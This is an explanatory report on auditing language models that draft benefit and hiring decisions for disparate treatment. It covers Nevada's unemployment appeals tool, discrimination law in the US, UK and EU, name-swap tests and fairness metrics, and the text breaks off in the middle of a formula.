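# Auditing language models that draft eligibility and case decisions for disparate treatment

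## What the models draft and where unequal treatment can enter

Public agencies and employers use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to prepare decisions about people. The model processes a case file and drafts a summary, an assessment, a recommendation, or sometimes the whole written decision. A caseworker reviews the draft and is responsible for the decision. In this report, "caseworker" includes recruiters and appeals referees as well as benefits staff.

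An audit for disparate treatment tests whether a drafting model treats people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that the law restricts as a basis for different treatment. A clear example is a model that recommends refusing a woman's claim and granting a man's on the same evidence. European and UK law call disparate treatment direct discrimination. Researchers designed most fairness metrics for scores and yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank grants a loan. Those metrics do not apply directly to a draft, because it is prose and a person may edit it before it takes effect.

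### Nevada's unemployment appeals tool

When a worker or an employer in Nevada disputes a decision on unemployment benefits, a referee at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. DETR has bought a tool from Google to draft that ruling. The tool takes in the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence, then recommends that the referee approve, deny or modify the claim. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, DETR chose to use retrieval-augmented generation instead of training a new model. With this technique, the software looks up relevant Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals and adds them to the model's input.

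The project grew out of a pandemic backlog that had passed 40,000 appeals by 2023. In June 2024, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that, according to DETR's head of information technology, Carl Stanfield, referees needed an average of three hours to review a hearing and write it up, while the software needed five minutes. The state approved the contract that August. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* put the price at $1,383,838. By March 2026 the expected total had risen to $2.6 million, of which DETR had spent about $1.1 million.

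Published accounts conflict on when the tool came into use. *Transforming Public Service*, a 2025 award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), reported that decision times had fallen by up to 75 percent. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (May 2025) also described the tool as running and credited it with helping to clear the backlog, but the backlog had already dropped below 5,000 by September 2024, when the launch was still months away. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch was still weeks away because accuracy had fallen short. The 2025 figures may come from tests or a limited pilot; DETR has not explained them. DETR had begun using the tool by September 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose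 oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026).

During testing on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both faults. The contract required a 90 percent success rate, measured by the share of decisions that state workers judged correct.

A tool can meet that threshold and still treat groups very unequally. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 appeals wrong, which meets the standard, and 200 of the appeals come from members of one minority group. If 60 of the errors fall on those 200 appeals and 40 on the other 800, the error rates are 30 percent and 5 percent, but the overall rate is the same as if the errors fell evenly. State workers also determine what counts as correct, so if referees had been harder on some claimants in the past, a model that reproduced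 their pattern could score well.

The public record contains little about bias testing. Stanfield told Gizmodo in 2024 that a governance committee would watch for bias and for hallucinations, which are fabricated statements that a model presents as fact. The committee would meet weekly while DETR tuned the system and quarterly after launch. A statewide policy from the same year forbids agencies from using AI to create discriminatory content. DETR rated "Case Consistency & Equity" as "Significantly Improved" in its award entry but gave no method or number. Neither that entry nor the press coverage describes a test that compared drafts across groups. DETR may have run one privately, but claimants have no published result to consult.

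The main safeguard is review by a referee. Sewell has said that no ruling goes out without human review. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it; one who disagrees revises it, and DETR then investigates the discrepancy. Stanfield estimated in 2025 that checking took three to five minutes, while an agency spokesperson said in 2026 that it took 10 to 30. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, objected that a referee who checks a draft properly saves little time, so the promised savings depend on cursory review. Stanfield answers that referees sat through the hearing and know what to look for. That is a fair point about factual mistakes, but it would be stronger if someone had measured how many mistakes referees catch. As of September 2026, nobody had reviewed cases where the system failed or where automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendation,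 may have contributed. Nevada's legislature will take up an oversight proposal in its session opening February 1, 2027.

### One case, from hearing to signature

Suppose a hotel housekeeper quits after her manager moves her to night shifts. Her mother is recovering from a stroke and cannot be alone at night. The hotel says she stopped showing up. DETR refuses benefits, and she appeals. Now suppose the model receives a second file, identical except that the housekeeper is a man, or has a name more common among Black Americans. A model might treat the two files differently in the ways described below, but only testing can show whether a given model does.

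The model first extracts facts. A hearing can last up to five hours, so the model will leave out most of what people said. It might keep the mother's stroke in the son's file, because a man providing care stands out, but drop it from the daughter's as ordinary family background. Later steps can't take an omitted need into account unless the model or the referee goes back to the transcript. As far as anyone knows, Nevada's trouble with unread documents was an ordinary defect, but the same defect becomes disparate treatment if it occurs more often for claimants from a particular group.

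The summary is the next step, and its emphasis can vary even when all the facts are present. "She asked twice for day shifts and the manager refused" and "she was unhappy with her schedule" can both come from the same ten minutes of testimony, but her choice looks forced in the first version and like a whim in the second.

In the assessment, the model applies the law to the summary. It has to weigh the housekeeper's word against the manager's, and it may treat the claimant's testimony as established in one file and as an unsupported allegation in the other. It also has to apply terms that call for judgment, and may apply them more harshly in one file than in the other. If a retrieval system supplies earlier appeals in which referees doubted certain kinds of claimant, the model could repeat that doubt in the new draft.

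The recommendation then reduces all this to a single outcome. Many differences in wording won't affect that outcome, because the evidence clearly favors approval or denial. In a close case, though, a slightly less sympathetic summary can turn an approval into a denial.

The model then writes the reasons. It might base the denial on the housekeeper's failure to give two weeks' notice, but leave the same failure out of the draft for the other file. Each explanation sounds legitimate on its own, but neither necessarily reflects what determined the output. The findings also matter after the ruling. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. A slanted finding may therefore be very hard to overturn once the referee signs it.

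Last, the referee edits and signs the draft. A referee who remembers the testimony about the stroke can put it back. But the referee never sees the draft the model would have written for the same case if the claimant belonged to another group. Both drafts may be competent, lawful and reasonable, and the unequal treatment exists only in the difference between them. Case-by-case review can therefore find errors but is poorly suited to finding disparities, however conscientious the reviewer. Referees can also introduce disparities by checking some claimants' drafts more closely than others'.

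Removing names may not prevent unequal treatment. Under the contract, Google has no access to personally identifiable information from the hearings, but a transcript contains many other cues about a person, such as a pregnancy, a husband, a church or a first job in another country.

### Fixed rules and discretionary tests

Some parts of the housekeeper's case leave far more room for these effects than others. An unemployment claim generally depends on whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether the job ended through no fault of the worker's own (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation as Due Process*).

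Once the wage records are settled, anyone can check by simple arithmetic whether the total earnings are above the limit. If the model passes one housekeeper and fails the other on identical wages, at least one of the drafts is wrong.

Deciding fault requires judgment. Unemployment law commonly lets people who quit keep their benefits if they had "good cause", which has no numerical test. If a housekeeper quits to care for a mother who had a stroke, a referee may have to decide whether it matters that a brother lives nearby, or whether the housekeeper should have asked for leave first. Two careful referees could disagree, and each could write a defensible ruling. A model could therefore consistently settle close calls in favor of one group without producing any draft that a reviewer would mark as incorrect. An auditor can detect this only by comparing many cases, or many versions of one case.

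The difference between fixed rules and discretionary tests is one of degree, because someone applying a fixed rule still has to decide which payments count as income and whether a blurred pay stub is good enough. Ho and colleagues put the number of separate requirements for assessing unemployment eligibility at 3,600, and a model can misapply any of them for some people and not others. Still, an auditor can check a model's use of a fixed rule against a correct answer, which a discretionary test doesn't have.

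Fixed rules do not prevent disparate impact, which arises when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Suppose the earnings limit shuts out many part-time workers, and more women than men work part time. A model could apply the limit identically to everyone, and women would still lose benefits more often. Swapping a man's name into a woman's file would not reveal this disparity, because the result would stay the same. Whether the limit is unlawful depends largely on the state's justification for it, which the law tests separately from disparate treatment.

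Allocative harm occurs when a person is unfairly denied a resource or an opportunity, such as a benefit or a job. The housekeeper suffers it if she misses out on weekly payments because of her sex. If the draft instead grants her appeal but describes her as "emotional" where it describes the man as "under strain", she gets the payments, but her file contains a demeaning stereotype. That stereotype can lead to allocative harm later if a caseworker relies on it in the next decision.

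### Drafting tools and flagging tools

The same sequence also appears outside unemployment appeals, often with fewer steps. Social workers in English councils use language models to summarise the records of adults who need care. The main concern there is the early steps, especially whether a summary plays down the needs of women or of men. Employers use models to summarise résumés, assess applicants and recommend whom to interview. A recruiter may then look only at the top of the list, so the model's draft on a rejected applicant might never be read by a person.

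Not every system labeled "AI" produces a draft, and Nevada has one that does and one that doesn't. Its Division of Social Services, a separate agency from DETR, bought software from the analytics company SAS for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit. The software scores each benefit determination monthly for the risk of a payment error, and workers investigate the highest-risk cases first. SAS says caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months.

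Ho and colleagues describe a model that Wisconsin used for unemployment claims during the pandemic. It was trained on past claims and estimated how likely an application was to deserve approval. It either released a claim from a hold or left it for a person to examine, and officials said that it never denied anyone. Even so, if it released one group's claims more readily than another's, eligible people in the second group would wait longer for money they were owed.

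Michigan's SNAP tool reviews case files before payment and flags discrepancies for eligibility staff, who remain responsible for the decision. It runs on Vertex AI, the Google platform that Nevada uses for its appeals drafts (News From The States, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). The state reported 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, but has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). In July 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan filed a records request for any assessment of bias or wrongful denials (*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

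An auditor needs to know whether staff see only a flag or also a written explanation. If they see only a flag, the audit can start by measuring how often the tool flags each group and how often those flags are wrong. If they also see a paragraph explaining why a household's income looks suspicious, the tool is partly a drafting tool, and the paragraph's wording can lead a caseworker to treat two households differently even when both receive the same flag.

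## Decide which legal and causal claim the audit must support

Suppose an auditor runs the housekeeper's appeal through a drafting model many times under a woman's name and many times under a man's, and the model recommends denial far more often for the woman. The auditor now knows that the name changes the draft, but whether the agency has broken the law depends on the country, on whether the decision concerns a job or a benefit, and, in the United States, on what somebody at the agency intended. It helps to choose the claim before designing the test, because evidence for one claim may be useless for another.

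### What a claimant must show in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. Employers seldom admit to a discriminatory reason, so courts let claimants rely on circumstantial evidence. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California said a claimant must allege that he belongs to a protected class, was qualified, and suffered an adverse action, and that either similarly situated people outside the class were treated better or other circumstances suggest discrimination. The employer can then offer a lawful reason, and the claimant can try to show that this reason is a pretext.

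"Because of" ordinarily means but-for causation. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), you change one thing at a time, and if the outcome changes, that thing is a but-for cause. An outcome can have several such causes, so a denial can depend both on the housekeeper's sex and on her failure to give notice. Since 1991, Title VII has also had an easier standard, under which a claimant can win by showing that the protected attribute was a "motivating factor". If the employer would have made the same decision without it, the claimant still wins, but the court cannot award damages. Age claims require but-for causation.

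A name-swap test follows the *Bostock* instruction almost literally, but it tests the model's draft, while the adverse action is the recruiter's decision. If the recruiter would have rejected the applicant whatever the draft recommended, the name did not cause the rejection. A claimant therefore also needs evidence that the recruiter's decision depended on the draft.

Someone claiming unemployment benefits is not the agency's employee, so Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not protect her. Title VI of the same Act covers programs that receive federal money, but it prohibits discrimination only on the basis of race, color or national origin. If the model treats a claimant worse because she is a woman, she needs another legal basis, such as the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection or Section 188 of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which binds state unemployment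 agencies and covers sex.

Title VI and equal protection claims both require proof of discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private claimants can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. It had defined discriminatory purpose for equal protection claims in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a preference for civil service jobs, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. Legislators knew the preference would disadvantage women. The Court still upheld it, because discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

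Benefits claimants may have another argument that needs no proof of intent. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates procedural due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and probably acts arbitrarily under administrative law. Their concern is wrongful denials in general, so an auditor would measure the error rate to support this argument, and could also break it down by group.

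### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

Direct discrimination in British law does not require a bad motive. Under the Equality Act 2010, a person discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than they treat "or would treat" others. The words "would treat" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, and swapping the name in a case file is one way to construct that person.

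In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the leading case on motive, the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. The council let people of state pension age swim free at its pool, and that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James, aged 61, had to pay 75 pence, while his wife, also 61, got in free. The Lords found discrimination because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex. The European Court of Justice ruled similarly the same year in *Dekker*, holding that an employer who refused to hire a pregnant woman was liable without proof of fault.

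Some name effects are still hard to classify. When no rule explicitly uses the protected attribute, British courts examine why the decision-maker acted, including reasons the person was unaware of. Courts developed that inquiry for human decision-makers, but Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some algorithmic decisions also qualify as direct discrimination. The classification matters because a deployer can justify indirect discrimination, the British and European counterpart of disparate impact, but generally cannot justify direct discrimination except on grounds of age. The Equality Act also shifts the burden of proof once a claimant establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination. A strong name-swap result looks like such a fact, provided the claimant can connect it to the tool and the kind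 of file in her own case.

Public bodies in Britain also have a duty to consider equality before anyone complains. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never tried to satisfy itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable race or sex bias. The ruling could be used against any council that summarises care records with a model it has not tested.

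### Whose intent counts when a model writes the draft

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using screening tools from Workday, a human resources software supplier, without getting one. In 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let his disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but the court followed Ninth Circuit precedent and held that awareness of a policy's adverse consequences is not enough to show intent. He may ask to restore the dismissed claims if Workday's records reveal evidence of intent.

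The court looked for intent in the company. Nobody in the case argued that the software had intent, and scholars disagree about whether the law should look for intent in software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. They worry that rules that require intent would then let deployers escape liability, and they would hold the people who build and use the programs to objective standards such as reasonable care.

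Another answer is that a claimant under Title VII must prove causation but no mental state. If the tool rejects an applicant under one name and accepts him under another, it has acted "because of" race on the *Bostock* reading, and the employer that relies on it is responsible. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that reads the statute narrowly, equates "because of" with but-for cause. But when the Supreme Court has excused claimants from proving hostility, the case has usually involved a written rule that named the attribute. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), for example, the employer made women pay more into the pension fund because women live longer. A drafting model contains no such written rule, and the employer may not have known that names affected the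 model's decisions.

An agency might receive an audit showing that its tool favors men's names and keep using it. Under *Feeney* and the *Mobley* order, the agency can argue that it kept the tool for speed and merely tolerated the side effect. But the Massachusetts preference in *Feeney* depended on military service, which some women had, while this tool's effect depends on names, which are a sign of sex itself. Knowingly keeping such a tool looks much more like adopting a rule against women. This seems the stronger argument, though the *Mobley* order did not decide it, because Mobley alleged only that Workday knew of unequal results. Either way, a claimant will be able to cite the audit as proof of what the agency knew and when.

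A caseworker's review does not necessarily break the causal link between a biased draft and the final decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about bias against military service, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to fire someone. A biased draft signed by an unbiased caseworker looks similar, except that the supervisor in *Staub* meant to get the employee fired.

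### Counterfactual fairness and what a name swap changes

Computer scientists have a formal definition that resembles the but-for test. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a causal model, which is a set of equations for how a person's characteristics and circumstances affect one another. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts, U the background factors that the model does not explain, and Ŷ the output. The output is counterfactually fair if, for every person with A = a and X = x, every possible output y and every alternative value a′,

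$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

Both sides describe the same person. The left side is the chance of output y with the person's actual attribute, and the right side is the chance had the attribute been a′. To calculate the right side, the auditor infers the background factors from the person's record, sets the attribute to a′, recalculates everything that depends on the attribute, and feeds the result to the system.

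The recalculation is the hard part because the counterfactual file could differ from the real one on nearly every page. If the housekeeper had been a man, the manager might not have moved him to nights, or the family might have expected a sister to look after their mother. To write the counterfactual file, an auditor needs a causal model of how sex affects work and family life, and any such model will be open to dispute.

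A name-swap test avoids this by leaving the rest of the file alone. Let r be the rest of the file, s and s′ two names signalling different groups, and Y a number taken from the draft, such as 1 for approval and 0 for denial. The test estimates the average difference over repeated runs:

$$\Delta(r) = E[Y(r, s')] - E[Y(r, s)]$$

If the difference is zero, the tool did not favor either name on average in that file, though its results may still be unstable across cases. A zero difference does not establish that the tool is counterfactually fair, because the move to night shifts appears in both versions. If the manager made that move because the housekeeper is a woman, changing the name leaves the unfairness in place.

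A "name swap" often changes more than the name. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made eight versions of the files of each of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, chosen at random regardless of race, and removed mentions of a husband, a wife or being a parent. These edits kept the versions consistent but removed cues that a real file would contain.

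To check that the models had picked up the signal, they asked each one to state the applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. The weaker results came mainly from less capable models that refused or gave unusable replies. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the check is worth copying. However, a model that can state an applicant's race on request may still ignore it when rating the application.

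When the team also removed names and pronouns, the gaps between groups' selection rates barely changed, and the models could still infer race and sex from what remained. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" protected characteristics. The Texas result concerns general-purpose language models, not Workday's products, but it shows that a model may identify such characteristics without being trained to. A statement about training therefore cannot establish whether a tool identifies or uses them.

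### The objection to switching race or sex

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, think this whole way of testing rests on a mistake about what race and sex are. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category, made up of the ways institutions and other people place and treat its members. An experiment instead treats race like a pill that one patient takes and an otherwise identical patient does not. If you hold fixed the neighborhood, the schooling and everything else that goes with being Black in America, nothing separate remains whose effect you could measure.

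Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the point to causal models in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram might have an arrow from sex to a student's choice of department, which treats sex as something that exists before the choice and causes it. They argue that many such features are part of what sex is as a social category. If so, nobody can change the value of sex while holding those features fixed.

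In the housekeeper example, caring for a parent can seem ordinary in the daughter's file and remarkable in the son's. An auditor who calls the two files "the same evidence" has already decided that this difference in meaning should not count. That may well be right, but it is a moral and legal judgment that the auditor cannot derive from the experiment.

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed avoiding this problem by studying the decision-maker's belief about a person's race, which can change between two readings of a file even though race itself is fixed. The auditor treats everything before that perception as background and asks what happens after it, so she doesn't have to imagine the housekeeper living her whole life as a man. Language models suit this approach especially well because an auditor can give a model the same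 file twice without the model retaining any memory of the first reading, which is impossible with a human referee. The effect is also obviously relevant to the law. If a claimant loses her benefits when the name on her file changes, a court can see that she may have a case without needing a theory of what race is.

Kohler-Hausmann answers that a signal works only by evoking the whole category, so it cannot isolate race any better. That is a good reason to describe the result modestly, as the effect of a particular signal in particular files, but the effect remains. The more serious difficulty is choosing what to hold fixed, because a name can suggest class or immigrant background as well as race, and other cues raise the same problem. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and a 1995 graduation date, and the court found it plausible that Workday's tools could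 infer his race and age from such details. If an auditor puts a white-sounding name on that résumé but keeps Morehouse, the file contains conflicting racial cues. Removing Morehouse would avoid the conflict but exclude one of the cues he is suing over from the test.

### What the law requires or rewards in December 2026

Disparate impact, unlike disparate treatment, has lost most of its federal support. Title VII still contains a three-step test for it. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. But on April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward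 as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew the disparate impact provisions of its Title VI rules.

In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to likely intent. It also concluded that employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department told businesses that using aptitude tests or criminal-background checks does not violate Title VII merely because groups' results differ. On June 30 the EEOC rescinded two older documents (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026)), and by October it had sent the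 White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines themselves for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The administration is also trying to end the annual demographic reports that tens of thousands of private employers file (ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026)).

None of this repeals the statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private and state-law impact claims survive. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows argues for applying those claims to AI screening. Federal agencies therefore no longer give employers a reason to test for impact, but the risk of a private suit still does. A test for disparate treatment is useful under either the DOJ's view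 or Burrows's, because the DOJ opinion treats impact as a means of detecting hidden intent, and a name effect bears more directly on intent than a gap in selection rates does.

The opinion also bears on what employers do after an audit. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court found that New Haven had committed disparate treatment by discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. An employer that adjusts scores to even out the racial mix runs the same risk. An employer that stops its tool from responding to names faces less risk, because it is removing unequal treatment without aiming for a particular racial mix.

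*Mobley v. Workday* now rests mainly on disparate impact, so tests of impact are useful for claims like these. Software vendors as well as employers have reason to run them, because the 2024 order accepted that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants can bring claims of disparate impact based on age, and in June she again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

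On November 10 Workday opposed certification of classes that it said could include millions of applicants, and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing over age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the available data did not include it. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections everywhere. Only the rates among all applicants could show whether the features made a difference. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, but the dispute already shows why agencies should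 record which files a model processed and what it produced.

**New York City's Local Law 144** requires a test for disparate impact but not for disparate treatment. Employers that use a covered hiring or promotion tool must publish an independent audit of its impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates by race and sex but not by age or disability. As Gaebler and colleagues note, an employer that finds a disparity doesn't have to act on it, and only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The law covers only tools that issue a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation, so a model that writes only a prose summary may fall outside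 it, even if the summary is slanted.

**State laws.** Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. It doesn't require an audit, but the wording gives employers a reason to test for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. California comes closest to rewarding an audit. Under rules in force since October 2025, courts and regulators there can consider the quality and scope of an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a claim. Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. It doesn't require either test, but employers have more reason to examine their software if they can't blame it. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that Colorado's law would require "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems from the end of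 June. Either kind of test could help show that an employer took such care. Colorado had already postponed the law once, so employers there should confirm its current text and start date.

**The EU AI Act.** The Act classifies systems that assess job applicants or eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Their providers will have to examine training and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and public bodies that deploy them will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Neither duty specifies a test for disparate treatment or disparate impact, and evidence of either would help to meet them. Both duties now start on December 2, 2027, after an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, unless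 they profile people, so a provider may argue that a tool that drafts summaries is exempt. European discrimination law already applies to the resulting decision, whether or not the tool is exempt.

| Claim the auditor wants to make | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The name changes the draft | The same files under different names, with enough repeated runs to separate the effect from random variation |
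| The name changed a person's outcome (but-for causation) | The above for files like hers, plus evidence that the caseworker would have decided differently with the other draft |
| A US employer or agency discriminated intentionally | Evidence of causation, plus evidence of purpose, such as instructions, settings, internal messages or the response to an earlier audit |
| Direct discrimination in the UK or EU | Less favourable treatment than a real or hypothetical person in comparable circumstances, because of the attribute; no hostile motive |
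| Disparate impact under Title VII | Outcomes of real applicants by group, the specific practice that caused the gap, and answers to the employer's justification, including any equally effective alternative |
| Compliance with Local Law 144's audit duty | An independent, published audit of impact ratios by race and sex |
| Counterfactual fairness | A causal model of how the attribute affects the rest of the file, with reasons to believe it |
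| The tool makes no meaningful difference between groups | A difference shown to be smaller than a margin fixed in advance, in a test that can detect a disparity inserted on purpose |

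## Turn a drafted decision into something fairness metrics can measure

Calculating an impact ratio requires counting who succeeded and who didn't. The draft in the housekeeper's appeal is several pages of prose, so an auditor has to decide what to count in it before applying any standard metric. Some metrics need only an approval or a denial, while others also need a correct answer to compare it with.

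### Comparing approval rates

Let D be the draft's recommendation, with 1 for approval and 0 for denial, and let A be the claimant's group. Demographic parity holds when every group has the same approval rate. For any groups a and b,

$$P(D = 1 \mid A = a) = P(D = 1 \mid A = b)$$

The impact ratio expresses a shortfall as a single number, by dividing each group's rate by the highest one:

$$IR_a = \frac{P(D = 1 \mid A = a)}{\max_b P(D = 1 \mid A = b)}$$

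The usual threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). Under their four-fifths rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. This is only a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

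The EEOC is now withdrawing these guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued one. Auditors will probably keep using the threshold after the withdrawal, because they use it by convention. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues apply it to New York City's audits in *Local Law 144* (2023), even though the city's law sets no pass mark.

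A worked example in the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York shows how much one decision can change the impact ratio for a small group. A hypothetical tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2 percent) and 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41.2 percent). The women's impact ratio is 0.789, just under four-fifths. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor exclude a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data if the published summary gives the reason.

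The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool approves 95 percent of one group's claims and 90 percent of another's, the impact ratio is 0.95, close to parity, but the second group is denied twice as often. For a tool that approves most claims, an audit should also report denial rates.

Both metrics assume a discrete decision and a known group. Real files often don't record the group, and New York's hypothetical audit leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer doesn't know. Neither metric measures whether the decisions were right. Some auditors add an outside benchmark. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes audits that compare a client's hires with US census figures. That comparison shows how representative the hires are, but not whether the tool treated two similar applicants differently.

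### Metrics that need a correct answer

Let Y be 1 if the claimant really is entitled to benefits and 0 if not. The true-positive rate is the share of entitled claimants whom the draft would approve. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the name "equal opportunity" to the requirement that this rate be the same in every group:

$$P(D = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = b)$$

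Their stricter standard, equalized odds, adds the same condition for claimants who are not entitled, so that the false-positive rates match too:

$$P(D = 1 \mid Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 \mid Y = 0, A = b)$$

Calibration applies to a score S between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision. Among claimants who score 0.7, about 70 percent should turn out to be entitled, whichever group they belong to:

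$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = a) = s$$

The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no recommendation is predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved claimants be entitled in each group.

All of these need a value for Y, but discretionary tests such as "good cause" don't supply one. Past rulings can stand in for Y, but they carry over any bias in how referees used to decide. Employers learn how well people perform only after hiring them, so their records lack this information for the people they rejected.

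Even with perfect labels, the metrics conflict when the share of people who are entitled, called the base rate, differs between groups. Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, with 600 entitled in the first and 300 in the second. A tool approves 90 percent of entitled claimants and 10 percent of the others in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. In the first group it approves 540 entitled people and 40 others, or 58 percent of all claimants. In the second it approves 270 entitled people and 70 others, or 34 percent. The impact ratio is 0.59, well below four-fifths. The tool also fails predictive parity, because 93 percent of its approvals are correct in the first group and 79 percent in the second.

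Better engineering won't remove the conflict. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true-positive rate and FPR for its false-positive rate. Then

$$P(D = 1) = p \cdot TPR + (1 - p) \cdot FPR$$

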